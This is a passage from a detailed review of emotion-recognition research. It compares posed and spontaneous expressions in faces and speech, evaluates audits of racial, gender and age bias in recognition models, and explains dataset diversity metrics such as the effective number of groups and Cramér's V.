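| BINED | Induced | 28% | 42.5 |
| DynEmo | Induced | 26% | 32.5 |

GEMEP, which contains portrayals by ten actors, is an exception among the databases that Krumhuber et al. counted as posed. Viewers rated a sample of its clips about as natural as those from the induced databases, and FACET did almost as badly on GEMEP as on BINED and DynEmo. Only 50 clips are weak evidence, but they suggest that "acted" covers very different material, and that a good actor's performance may be closer to real behaviour than a face held for the camera.

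Head movement could explain part of the pattern. FACET did better on UT Dallas, where people kept fairly still, than on any of the three databases with a lot of head movement. Across the whole collection, accuracy was lower when heads were tilted or moving. Some of the loss on induced expressions may therefore be scenario bias, because people who forget about the camera don't keep facing it.

Krumhuber et al. also scored how closely each face matched the textbook combination of action units for its emotion, such as raised cheeks and lip corners for happiness. Posed faces averaged 50.8 and induced ones 34.3, and this score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in whether FACET was right. Choosing the strongest moment of an expression can also make the task easier. Kim, Küster and colleagues (2023), in *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions*, found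 that a single image from the peak of an expression was at least as recognisable as the video. Photographs in many posed corpora capture this peak.

Dupré and colleagues attribute the weaker results on induced faces partly to training, since most systems are trained on posed or acted material. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it compares eight finished products rather than the same system trained on different data. Affectiva's AFFDEX is a reason to doubt the explanation, since it was trained on people watching emotional videos but ranked only sixth overall.

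AFFDEX also did poorly in a newer test. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) reports an accuracy of 34.4% on 250 clips from five databases of induced expressions, where guessing would give 20%. The software recognised 94% of happy clips but only 24% each of surprised and disgusted ones, 16% of fearful ones and 14% of sad ones. It also labelled 85 of the 200 other clips happy, so only about one in three of its "happiness" labels was correct. It relied heavily on one action unit, AU12, the raising of the lip corners. People also smile when they are embarrassed or nervous, among other reasons, and the software's training on induced faces had not enabled it to distinguish these smiles from happy ones.

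### When people find the expressions harder too

A model can miss an emotion because it has learned the wrong cues or because the face does not show the emotion clearly. Comparing its loss with that of human viewers helps separate these explanations:

extra loss = (model on posed − model on induced) − (people on posed − people on induced)

If a model falls from 80% to 50% while people fall from 85% to 65%, the model loses 30 points and people lose 20. The difficulty of the clips does not explain the model's extra 10-point loss.

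Krumhuber et al. ran this comparison on a small sample, with two clips per emotion from each database. People and FACET were equally accurate overall, at about 65%, and both did better on posed faces. The paper reports the size of this advantage as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It was 0.91 for people and 0.50 for FACET, but these values are hard to compare directly because FACET's scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 40 points against 26 for people. Multiplying *d* by the standard deviation gives a drop of roughly 24 points for people and 20 for FACET on spontaneous faces, so by this estimate FACET lost no more accuracy than people did.

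*Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions* found that a machine classifier beat people on posed faces with textbook expression patterns but only about matched them on spontaneous ones, so its advantage depended on the posing.

Emotion-recognition software can fail on subtle expressions that people still usually recognise. Dupré and colleagues cite an experiment by Yitzhak and others with CERT, a forerunner of FACET. CERT recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people's accuracy fell from 88% to 79%, so CERT's drop was 59 points larger. The subtle expressions were not spontaneous, so the result shows the effect of subtlety rather than of acting.

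It is well established that people recognize spontaneous expressions less accurately than posed ones. Different databases show different people, which weakens comparisons between them, so Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, filmed the same people twice in the same room. Forty Dutch and 39 Chinese participants first described an event that had made them feel a given emotion, then posed that emotion. Participants chose the few seconds of each recording that they thought best represented the emotion. Viewers from the same country watched the clips without sound and picked one of eight emotions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

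| Viewers | Posed | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 32.5% | 18.7% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 18.7% |

Dutch viewers recognised joy in 57% of posed clips and 32% of induced ones. They recognised anger in 37% of posed clips and 17% of induced ones. A model that reproduced these viewers' judgements perfectly would also score about 19% on the induced clips, and that score would not indicate a fault in its training.

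The comparison is still imperfect because people posed in silence but talked while describing their memories, so speech shaped their mouths in the induced clips. They also rated the emotion they felt while remembering as moderate, averaging 5.6 out of 10 in the Dutch group. Someone overcome with anger might be easier to read than someone describing a memory of it.

For voices, the difficulty of labelling depends on the emotion. When Palotti and colleagues relabelled samples of their four corpora, the three annotators agreed only slightly more on acted clips than on in-the-wild ones (0.30 against 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). For fear, agreement was 0.41 on acted clips and 0.09 on in-the-wild ones. For happiness, it was higher on in-the-wild clips, at 0.39 against 0.21. A low score for fear on in-the-wild clips is therefore weak evidence against a model, because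 listeners agreed so little on which voices were afraid.

Average losses in accuracy can hide mistakes that only the machine makes, so Dupré and colleagues also compared the emotions that people mixed up with those that machines mixed up. The patterns were similar for posed expressions but much less similar for induced ones. A developer could also check how well viewers agreed on each clip that the model got wrong. If nearly all of them agreed with the label, the error suggests a fault in the model, but if they were divided, the expression may have been unclear.

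### The case for using actors

Scherer and Bänziger defend the use of actors in *On the use of actor portrayals in research on emotional expression*, arguing that real emotions are rare, brief and hard to record. The spontaneous and induced corpora support this argument. The 470 UT Dallas clips that Dupré and colleagues used include three of anger and 13 of fear, while BU-4DFE has 78 of each. The 2026 test of AFFDEX excluded anger because the five databases together contained too little of it.

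Dusha allows a rough estimate of how much labelling it would take to replace acted clips with spontaneous ones. The acted part has 23,316 sad clips. Sad clips make up 1.3% of the podcast part, so finding the same number in podcasts would mean labelling about 1.8 million segments. A program could reduce this work by first searching for promising passages, but it would then influence which kinds of sadness entered the corpus.

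Actors also make controlled comparisons possible, because several people can say the same sentence in each emotion, so the words don't reveal the label. Actors can agree in advance to share the recordings, as IEMOCAP's designers stressed. Getting consent from someone who is frightened or grieving is much harder, and provoking strong fear or rage for research would raise serious ethical problems.

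These are good reasons to record actors, but they do not show that acted clips improve a model's results on spontaneous emotion. There is little evidence for that. Palotti and colleagues found that training on acted data worked as well as training on in-the-wild data, but their models were very weak. Kondratenko and colleagues recommend the acted part of their dataset for pretraining and the podcasts for adapting and testing a model, but they report no comparison with training on the podcasts alone. Bano and colleagues improved fear recognition on MELD by pretraining on film clips, but MELD is also acted.

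An acted corpus may be most useful for the emotions that spontaneous corpora lack. A developer could train on podcasts, add acted fear and anger, and check whether recall for those emotions rises on podcast clips without more false alarms on neutral speech.

### Pretrained and multimodal models

Large pretrained networks might reduce the performance lost by training on acted speech. They first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, so they already have some information about many voices and rooms before they are trained on acted examples. Palotti and colleagues used one such network, HuBERT, and found that acted and in-the-wild training data worked equally well when the model was tested on in-the-wild speech.

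Palotti and colleagues did not train the same network without pretraining, so their result does not show that pretraining closed a gap between acted and spontaneous training data. There may have been no gap to close. Testing this would take four models, with the network trained on acted clips and on spontaneous clips, each with and without pretraining. If acted training scored 10 points lower than spontaneous training without pretraining, and 3 points lower with it, pretraining would have narrowed the gap by 7 points. Palotti and colleagues also tested only emotion categories, and the result could differ for valence or arousal.

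MSP-Podcast would be a suitable test corpus because it labels emotion both by category and on scales. Its designers searched podcasts for emotional passages, so it should contain more emotion than a random selection. In 2025, the speech conference Interspeech hosted a challenge on naturalistic emotion that used MSP-Podcast for both training and testing, so the scores measure how well models trained on podcasts recognise emotion in podcasts. Measuring how much worse the same models perform after training on acted speech would require training them on recordings of actors as well.

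Multimodal language models, which accept sound and images as well as text, can label emotions without being trained for the task. *EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a new benchmark in English and Chinese. Google's Gemini-3 reached about 61% accuracy on seven categories without further training, and some of its errors came from answering "neutral" too often. Qwen-3 reached 70.3% after training on the benchmark's own data, and its F1 for disgust rose from 0.30 to 0.75. Labelled examples thus greatly improved recognition of rare emotions, even in a model already trained on enormous amounts of other data.

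A score of 70% may be closer to the practical limit than it seems. In the Chinese part of the benchmark, all three annotators chose the same category for only 45% of the clips. Guo and colleagues also changed about a quarter of the labels on the clips they took from MELD. Some of the improvement from training could come from learning how these annotators use the categories.

Guo and colleagues criticise IEMOCAP for lacking the spontaneity of real life, but much of their own benchmark is also acted. More than half of its short clips come from *Friends*, via MELD, and its 50 longer monologues come from films and television dramas, so the models were tested on acted emotion in at least those parts.

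## Unequal errors by race, gender and adult age

Average scores on acted or spontaneous material can hide large differences between groups. Among adults, the best-supported difference is by age. Two research teams tested a total of nine face systems on the same studio photographs, and all nine did worst on people aged 69 to 80. The evidence on race suggests that systems read Black faces more negatively, but the published measures are weaker than they look. Gender gaps are often small on average but larger for individual emotions, and their direction varies between corpora.

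### Basketball players and two commercial services

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of professional basketball players. Both scored Black players higher on negative emotions, on average, than white players. Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores even among players who smiled equally. Microsoft's service gave them higher contempt scores, mainly when the expression was ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as smiles widened.

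In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that, on average, Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white faces, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ scored one smiling Black player, Collison, nearly as high for anger as for happiness.

These are differences in output, not error rates, because nobody had established which emotion each photograph showed. A ratio also doesn't show how large the scores are. Doubling an average anger score from 1% to 2% would rarely change which emotion scores highest. The comparison of players with equal smiles is the strongest part of the audit because it rules out the simplest explanation, that the white players smiled more. The two groups could still have differed in other ways, such as how far they lowered their brows.

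### Small groups in RAF-DB

To compare errors across groups, researchers need images labelled by both emotion and group, as in RAF-DB. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) used RAF-DB to train ResNet-18, a standard image network, on seven expressions. They trained it once on the original photographs and once with augmentation, which adds variety by randomly cropping, rotating and mirroring them. The scores below are recall averaged over the seven expressions, so the many happy faces do not dominate.

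| Group in the test set | Images | Original photographs | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,257 | 65.3% | 72.3% |
| Women | 1,619 | 63.5% | 74.1% |
| Caucasian | 2,225 | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| African-American | 204 | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Asian | 447 | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| Aged 20–39 | 1,654 | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Aged 40–69 | 501 | 65.0% | 73.8% |
| Aged 70 or over | 92 | 51.3% | 60.8% |

The model scored about 14 points lower on people over 70 than on those aged 20 to 39, with or without augmentation. The racial group with the fewest images had the highest score, so a small share of the corpus did not always lead to more errors.

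The second result is fragile, as Xu and colleagues warn. The test set has only five frightened African-American faces, so a change in how the model classifies one of them can shift recall for fear by 20 points and the group's average by almost 3. The model trained on the original photographs scored 77.0% on African-American men and 61.6% on African-American women. With augmentation, it scored 66.4% on the men and 87.6% on the women. A reversal of that size is far more likely to come from a handful of images than from a real change in how well the model recognizes women's emotions.

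Xu and colleagues measured fairness as the worst group's score divided by the best group's. They raised this ratio by training a network whose internal features do not reveal a person's race, gender or age. For age, their figures imply a rise from 76% to 81%. The score for people over 70 rose by only 1.4 points. The ratio rose mostly because the score for the previous best group, children under four, fell from 80.2% to 65.0%.

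### Older adults

Age gaps do not appear in every test. *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), the report on a competition that used photographs from the web, gives one system's emotion accuracy as 93.8% for people under 20, 94.3% for those aged 20 to 39 and 94.1% for those 40 and older. The oldest group was so broad that good results for 45-year-olds could have masked poor results for 75-year-olds.

In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021) tested four commercial systems, from Amazon, Face++, Microsoft and Sighthound, on young (19 to 31), middle-aged (39 to 55) and older (69 to 80) adults. The photos came from FACES, a database of 171 adults who posed six expressions in a studio with the same lighting and background. All four systems were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults, for whom none exceeded 68%. Gender did not explain the gap. According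 to *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), the gap was largest for angry and neutral faces.

Because everyone posed in the same studio, the recording situation cannot explain the difference between the age groups, but older faces might be harder to read. Kim and colleagues discounted this, writing that human judges had identified the emotions with at least 95% accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, reexamined the database's ratings from 154 people and found that they chose the intended expression for 85% of young faces and 76% of older ones. Older raters had no advantage on older faces.

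Wang then tested five open models, each trained on either RAF-DB or AffectNet. All five did worse on older faces, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. The best model scored 92.0% on young faces and 78.2% on older ones. The next table gives the change from young to older faces in percentage points. It leaves out the models' "surprise" output because the human raters did not have that option.

| Expression | Models trained on RAF-DB | Models trained on AffectNet | People |
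|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −18.7 | +2.2 | −11.4 |
| Disgust | −30.5 | −1.3 | −13.1 |
| Fear | −37.3 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Happiness | −0.3 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Neutral | −9.7 | −60.7 | −11.3 |
| Sadness | −1.3 | −10.5 | −12.8 |
| All | −16.3 | −11.7 | −8.6 |

For the AffectNet models, the bottom row does not support Wang's conclusion that most of the gap lies in the models, because they lost only 3 points more than people did. For the RAF-DB models, people's loss is about half of the total. The evidence that the models are at fault is much stronger for particular expressions. The AffectNet models classified most neutral older faces as sad or angry, including 56% of those that at least nine in ten raters had recognised as neutral. In a care home, where residents' faces are often at rest, such a model would repeatedly classify residents as distressed when people would see neutral faces.

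Wang ruled out several other causes. The age gap remained after adjusting for lighting and exposure, and it appeared at every strength of expression. Cropping the images with a wider margin around the face lowered the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young adults by 26 to 44 points, but the age gap, pooled over all five models, stayed between 12 and 14 points.

A further experiment comes close to separating demographic bias from scenario bias. Wang kept each network fixed and retrained only its last layer, which turns the network's internal measurements into an emotion. One version learned from 36 young people in FACES and another from 36 older people. For a model called POSTER++, originally trained on RAF-DB, accuracy on older people who were not in the training data changed as follows:

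- It was 60.7% for the model as released.
- It was 73.7% after retraining on young people from the studio.
- It was 87.4% after retraining on older people from the studio.

The first gain, of 13 points, comes from adapting to posed studio photographs and from dropping "surprise" as a possible answer. It cannot come from training on older faces. The second gain, of about 14 points, comes from the age of the faces used in training. Retraining on equal numbers of young and older people achieved most of this gain in all five models, so a fairly small number of older faces can help a lot, at least when they are photographed in the same studio as the people in the test.

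Some software may have no such gap. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review, describes a test in which the commercial program FaceReader's answers agreed closely with people's for young, middle-aged and elderly adults (kappa above 0.8). But the test used only 80 faces, all computer-generated, and a generated smile on an older face may be clearer than a real one.

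### Gender gaps in speech

The largest audit of voice models is *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It trained 96 models, pairing each of six corpora with 15 pretrained speech networks and one simple set of sound measurements. Overall F1 was usually slightly higher for women. The gap between women and men on single emotions averaged about 3 points on IEMOCAP, which has only ten speakers, too few for a firm comparison, and about 10 points on BIIC-Podcast, a corpus of Mandarin podcasts. On BIIC-Podcast, F1 was about 29 points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech.

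The gaps differed little between speech networks but widely between corpora. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the gaps with the mix of emotions in the training data. They tested, for example, whether a model was better at recognising happy women than happy men when women had a larger share of happy clips. In the four acted corpora, the correlation was strong for most models. With HuBERT, it was 0.98 on MSP-IMPROV and 0.82 on CREMA-D. On the two podcast corpora it was around 0.4.

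This suggests that models learn to link an emotion with a gender, the stereotypical bias that film casting could also produce, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, MSP-IMPROV has four emotions, so each of its correlations is calculated from only four points. Second, F1 is lower when an emotion is rarer in the test data, as in Dusha's podcasts, even if the model's error rates are unchanged. Training and test clips come from the same corpora, so a gender with more happy clips in training probably has more in the test data too, and this alone could produce part of the correlation. Comparing recall and false-alarm rates would avoid the second problem.

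Valence and arousal scores do not consistently favour one gender either. *EMOVOME* (2024) cites a test on MSP-Podcast in which the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for arousal was 0.234 lower for women than for men, and another in which most models predicted valence better for women.

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended such audits to language models that accept speech. Each model received 3,000 test clips from a version of the sitcom corpus MELD in English, Japanese and German, first as sound alone and then with a correct transcript. "Gap" in the table is the average difference between women and men across recall, false alarms, F1 and accuracy. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

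| Model | F1, sound | Gap | F1, sound and text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 5.5 | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| Voxtral Mini | 44.8 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 45.9 | 4.4 | 52.7 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 4.0 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 32.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio after fairness training | 51.4 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 3.5 |

Adding the words narrowed the gap in three of the five untrained models and widened it in two. Ultravox had the smallest gap on sound alone, but it was also the least accurate. This measure counts a model as fair if it fails equally often for every group, even if it is too inaccurate to be useful. These models are older and mostly small, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

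The last row shows the researchers' own remedy. During training, they calculated the average error for women and for men in each language, took the largest difference between the two, and added its square to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

training loss = average error + λ · (largest gender difference in any language)²

The weight λ grows while the gap on a separate set of clips is too large. On sound alone, this method reduced the gap to 4.3 points, from 5.0 with ordinary training on the same clips. With transcripts, it made no real difference (3.4 against 3.5 points). Holding λ at a high value reduced the gap to about 2.5 points but lowered F1 to about 30, below the untrained model's score.

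Pang and colleagues reused the same scenes in three languages to separate the effect of language from that of the corpus. They could not fully separate the two, because the Japanese and German voices presumably belong to different actors. A few leading roles also dominate a sitcom, so the 3,000 clips contain far fewer than 3,000 independent voices. Green, Shang and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with faces in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*. All four of their models treated women and men differently, but the data came from only 25 patients, and images of every patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

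### Posed photographs and smiling faces

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined both the photographs that models learn from and the models' outputs. For the first part, they drew 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion label, and judged whether each expression was posed. They applied different rules to smiles and to other expressions:

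- A smile counted as posed if the lip corners were raised (AU12) and the lips parted (AU25) but the cheeks were not raised (AU6).
- Any other expression counted as posed if the person was a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, if the background was a single plain colour, or if the person looked straight at the camera in strong light that was not sunlight.

By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample were posed. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

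The rules detect staging better than they detect posing. A person may burst out laughing in front of a studio backdrop, or hold a smile for a friend's camera in a busy park. People also smile politely in conversation, unprompted, without raising their cheeks. Khan and Stinson did not test the rules on photographs whose history they knew, so the number of wrong judgements is unknown. They also counted film acting as posing, although performing a role is different from holding an expression for a photographer.

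The percentages also do not describe the two corpora as a whole. Happy faces make up 47% of AffectNet's hand-labelled training images but an eighth of a sample with equal numbers of eight labels. If happy faces are posed more or less often than others, the share of posed images in the full corpus will differ from the share in the sample. Khan and Stinson also report that their result is statistically significant, but they tested it against the assumption that no images were posed, which is implausible for photographs from the web. Even if the figures are far off, these corpora contain many posed images, so a good score on them is poor evidence of how well a system recognises spontaneous expressions.

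For the second part, Khan and Stinson ran two models, one trained on each corpus, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs labeled by perceived race. They selected up to 50 images for each combination of race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all, and noted which people were smiling or had a neutral face. They then looked only at the faces that a model had labeled as showing anger, sadness, contempt or disgust.

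| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The paper does not list a smiling share for Middle Eastern faces. The difference from White faces was statistically significant for every group when faces were neutral, and for every group except Middle Eastern and Latino people when they smiled. Smiling and neutral faces together account for 56% of the negative outputs for White people and 84% for Black people.

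It is tempting to read the first column as "the model calls 33% of smiling Black people angry or sad". It measures something else. The column starts from the negative outputs and asks how many of those people were smiling. An error rate would start from the smiling people and ask how many received a negative output. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
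|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 600 | 600 |
| Smiling faces with a negative output | 30 | 30 |
| Frowning faces, all with a negative output | 100 | 60 |
| Smiling share of negative outputs | 23% | 33% |
| Error rate on smiling faces | 5% | 5% |

The model makes the same mistakes in both groups. The share is higher in group B only because fewer people in its photographs are frowning. Khan and Stinson assumed that an unbiased model would produce equal shares, but that holds only if the mix of expressions is the same in every group, and they do not report the mix. Their result is compatible with a serious racial bias, and Rhue's comparison of faces with equal smiles makes one more plausible, but it does not establish whether these two models are biased or by how much. Counting the smiling faces of each race in FairFace and calculating the share that received a negative output would answer both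 questions.

### New group labels and new splits

Many face databases do not record race or age, and their test sets can be too small to compare groups. Only 27 of the 3,999 images in AffectNet's usual test set show people aged 70 or over. *Bridging the Gap* (Hu, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2024) added age, gender and race labels to six face databases. Two people labelled about 20,000 images from each database, and a model trained on their labels labelled the rest. The researchers then split each database again into training (55%), validation (15%) and test (30%) sets, keeping the mix of emotions and groups similar across the three. AffectNet's new test set has 87,710 images, including 1,061 of people aged 70 or over.

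The new split changed which methods looked best. The table gives results for AffectNet with seven emotions. The last three columns show how much the models' outputs differed between groups, in percentage points (the statistical parity measure).

| Method | F1 | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 62.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| MA-Net | 62.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| DAN | 58.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
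| ResNet-18 | 58.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| MT-EffNet | 57.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

DAN and MT-EffNet outperformed EAC and MA-Net on the old split. On the new split, DAN matched ResNet-18, a standard network not designed specifically for faces, and MT-EffNet did worse than ResNet-18.

Hu and colleagues attribute the change to fairness, arguing that DAN and MT-EffNet cope less well with a more varied population. The table gives little support for this, since no two methods differ by more than about one point on any of the three measures. When contempt was added as an eighth emotion, DAN's outputs did differ more by age than EAC's (22.5 against 14.8 points), but MT-EffNet's were close to EAC's. Changes to the data could also have reordered the methods. The old test set had about 500 images of each emotion, while nearly half the images in the new one are labelled happy, and the new training set is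 45% smaller.

The larger, better-mixed test is a clear improvement because it allows separate results for people over 70, but it keeps the old emotion labels. If AffectNet's annotators tended to see sadness in older people's resting faces, a model that learned this tendency would score well on both splits. The error would appear only on photographs like those in FACES, where the label is the expression the person was asked to make. That may be why models trained on AffectNet perform similarly across groups on AffectNet but fail on older people's neutral faces elsewhere, although nobody has tested this explanation.

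### When annotators read the same expression differently

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, looked for this kind of habit with respect to gender. Women in a corpus may have more "happy" labels because they smile more in its photographs, or because annotators more readily call a smiling woman happy. To tell these apart, the researchers compared women and men with the same facial movements. Labels are unbiased in their sense if

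Pr(labelled happy | action units, woman) = Pr(labelled happy | action units, man)

They measured the movements with OpenFace, a program that detects action units. They first checked it on 24,600 photographs hand-coded by experts and found it equally accurate for both genders. The table covers faces with both raised cheeks and raised lip corners, the textbook signs of happiness.

| Corpus | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy |
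|---|---|---|
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| Chicago Face Database (studio) | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| KDEF (studio) | 83.8% | 77.1% |

In the three web corpora, annotators called women happy 7 to 10 percentage points more often than men with the same facial movements, and they called men angry more often than women. The studio corpora showed no significant difference. Chen and Joo suggest this is because experts checked those images more carefully. A simpler explanation is that people in a studio pose a requested expression, so the label can come from the request rather than an annotator's impression. The studio corpora are also small, so a real difference of several points could go undetected.

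Balancing a sample by gender does not remove bias in its labels. At RAF-DB's rates, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women smiled in the same way, 808 of the men and 905 of the women would be labeled "happy". A model trained on these labels would learn to predict happiness more often for women than for men with the same smile.

Chen and Joo tested whether this happens. They trained a model on ExpW and ran it on studio photographs in which equal shares of women and men were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy, a gap of 5.7 points. They then randomly changed some of ExpW's labels until women and men with the same action units were labelled happy equally often, and trained a second model. The gap fell to 0.5 points. But they also trained the second model on a sample with equal numbers of women and men for each combination of action units, so the experiment does not isolate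 the effect of the labels.

In a second experiment, Chen and Joo kept the labels unchanged and added a term to the training loss that pushes the network to represent two faces similarly if their action units match, whatever their gender. Over five runs, the average gap fell from 5.9 points to 0.6. Four existing methods, most of them designed for skewed samples, left gaps between 2.9 and 7.6 points. Results varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 3.5 points for the ordinary model, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks from the averages.

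The main weakness of this work is its dependence on OpenFace. Even if OpenFace is equally accurate for women and men, it could make different kinds of errors for each. If it missed slight smiles more often in women than in men, some women in the "no smile" group would be smiling, and annotators would be right to call them happy.

It remains unclear whether annotators label emotions differently by race. Chen and Joo found no systematic difference in "happy" labels between racial groups, but they called for tests on more balanced corpora because white people dominate the existing ones. Khan and Stinson could not check for stereotypes in the labels of dark-skinned people because only 4% of the images they sampled showed the darkest skin tones. They cite psychological research in which people judged faces of another race more negatively, and school research in which observers saw anger more often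 in Black children than in white children. If annotators of face corpora share these biases, adding photographs of Black people labeled by those annotators would give a model more examples of the bias.

### Whether a face reveals an emotion at all

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues raised a more basic objection in their 2019 review, arguing that facial movements do not reliably reveal what a person feels. People express the same emotion differently depending on who they are and the situation, and the same movement can accompany several emotions or none. If so, the labels are a poor guide to emotion for everyone, and unequal errors are only part of the problem. The objection matters in practice because many commercial products take their categories from Ekman's theory of basic emotions, according to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*.

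One reply is that a model recognises only what a face displays, not the person's underlying state. By that standard, a model that labels a polite smile "happy" is correct. This reply is consistent, but many buyers want to know the underlying state. Georgiou and colleagues, who draw this distinction, list lie detection and depression assessment among the field's applications, and both require more than the display alone.

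Khan and Stinson prefer the psychologist Alan Fridlund's theory that expressions are social signals people send one another. They recommend using the software to convey what someone means to show, for instance in communication tools, rather than to judge what someone feels. The software would then not have to infer feelings, but it would still have to work out what a smile means in a particular exchange, where it may be a greeting, an apology or a refusal.

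Defenders of emotion inference can also argue that a weak link between expression and emotion is still informative. Suppose people are happy 30% of the time, and smile in half of their happy moments and a fifth of their other moments. A smile then raises the probability of happiness from 30% to 52%. That could be useful for comparing how two large audiences respond to a film, but inferring that one person is happy because they are smiling would be wrong almost half the time.

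The objection means that wider samples can fix only some of these errors. They can help a model recognise the same expression on different faces, as the retraining on older adults in FACES did, but they can't add information that the face does not contain. For example, a model that detected every smile would find 50% of the happy moments in a group that smiled during half of them, but only 25% in a group that smiled during a quarter. Adding thousands of people from the second group would not help, because neither the model nor the annotators can tell from an unsmiling face that the person is happy. To reduce that gap, researchers would have to record what people say they feel and what is happening around them, across many situations as well as many kinds of people.

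## Measuring who is in a corpus and tracing the effect on models

Most emotion corpora contain about as many women as men, but few children, older people or Black people. The best-controlled experiments, which concern gender in photographs, suggest that how a group is distributed across the emotion labels matters more than its share of the corpus. When researchers removed women from a whole training set, the model's recall was on average 6 points lower for women than for men, but when they removed women only from the angry faces, recall for anger was 44 points lower for women.

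### A review of 130 corpora

*Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) examines 130 corpora published between 1996 and 2020. Of these, 55 contain only sound, 48 contain only images or silent video, and 27 contain both. The team searched two catalogues of research papers, read the relevant review articles in full, and wrote a program that looked for the names of further corpora in abstracts. The program's results left out names that occurred fewer than four times, so the review covers well-known corpora better than obscure ones.

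The corpora are largely balanced by gender but not by age. Most include people between 20 and 40, and far fewer include children or anyone over 65. Among corpora that give an age range, the average range is 20 to 45. White people appear in 33 of the 46 corpora that give figures for ethnicity, with an average share of 81%. Asian people appear in 31, making up most of some corpora and very little of others. Black people appear in eight, with an average share of 9%, and are always a minority. The same is true of Latino people, whose average share is 7%.

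Many corpora do not come with this information at all.

| Fact reported | For the people recorded | For the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women and men | 94 of 130 | 18 of 130 |
| Age range | 49 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Anything about ethnicity | 53 of 130 | 13 of 130 |

The last column looks worse than it is because some acted corpora have no outside annotators. But even among the 54 corpora known to have used outside annotators, at most a third report the annotators' gender. Some psychological research suggests that people read the faces of their own group more accurately, but users of these corpora usually cannot check whether this affected the labels.

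The age figures probably overstate how diverse the corpora are. Saakyan and colleagues had to work from age ranges, so a corpus of people aged 19 to 48 counted as including teenagers, even if only one person was 19. Each corpus also counted once, whether it had ten speakers or a thousand.

### Effective groups

Percentages are awkward to compare when one corpus has three age groups and another has nine. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, tried 17 measures on 20 face corpora and found many of them redundant. For representational bias, meaning unequal shares of groups, they recommend one that ecologists use to describe the variety of species in a habitat. With *p* for the share of each group, it is

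effective number of groups = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The sum inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy. For a corpus with 80% adults, 15% older people and 5% children, the three terms are 0.179, 0.285 and 0.150, which add up to 0.613. Since exp(0.613) is about 1.85, the corpus is only as varied as one with 1.85 groups of equal size, even though it has three age groups. Three equal groups would give 3, and a corpus of only adults would give 1.

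The score does not show which groups are large and which are small. A corpus with 80% children and 5% adults would also score 1.85, although it would suit a very different product. The score also does not depend on the number of people. In a corpus of 200 people, 5% is ten children, too few to test a model on.

### Links between a group and a label

A model can learn to associate gender with emotion even when its training corpus has equal numbers of women and men.

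| | Happy | Angry | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Men | 200 | 150 | 150 | 500 |

The effective number of genders is 2, a perfect score. But if gender and label were unrelated, there would be 250 happy women and 100 angry ones. For stereotypical bias, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend Cramér's V, which measures how far the table departs from those expected counts:

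χ² = Σ (actual count − expected count)² / expected count

V = √[(χ² / number of images) / (smaller of groups − 1 and labels − 1)]

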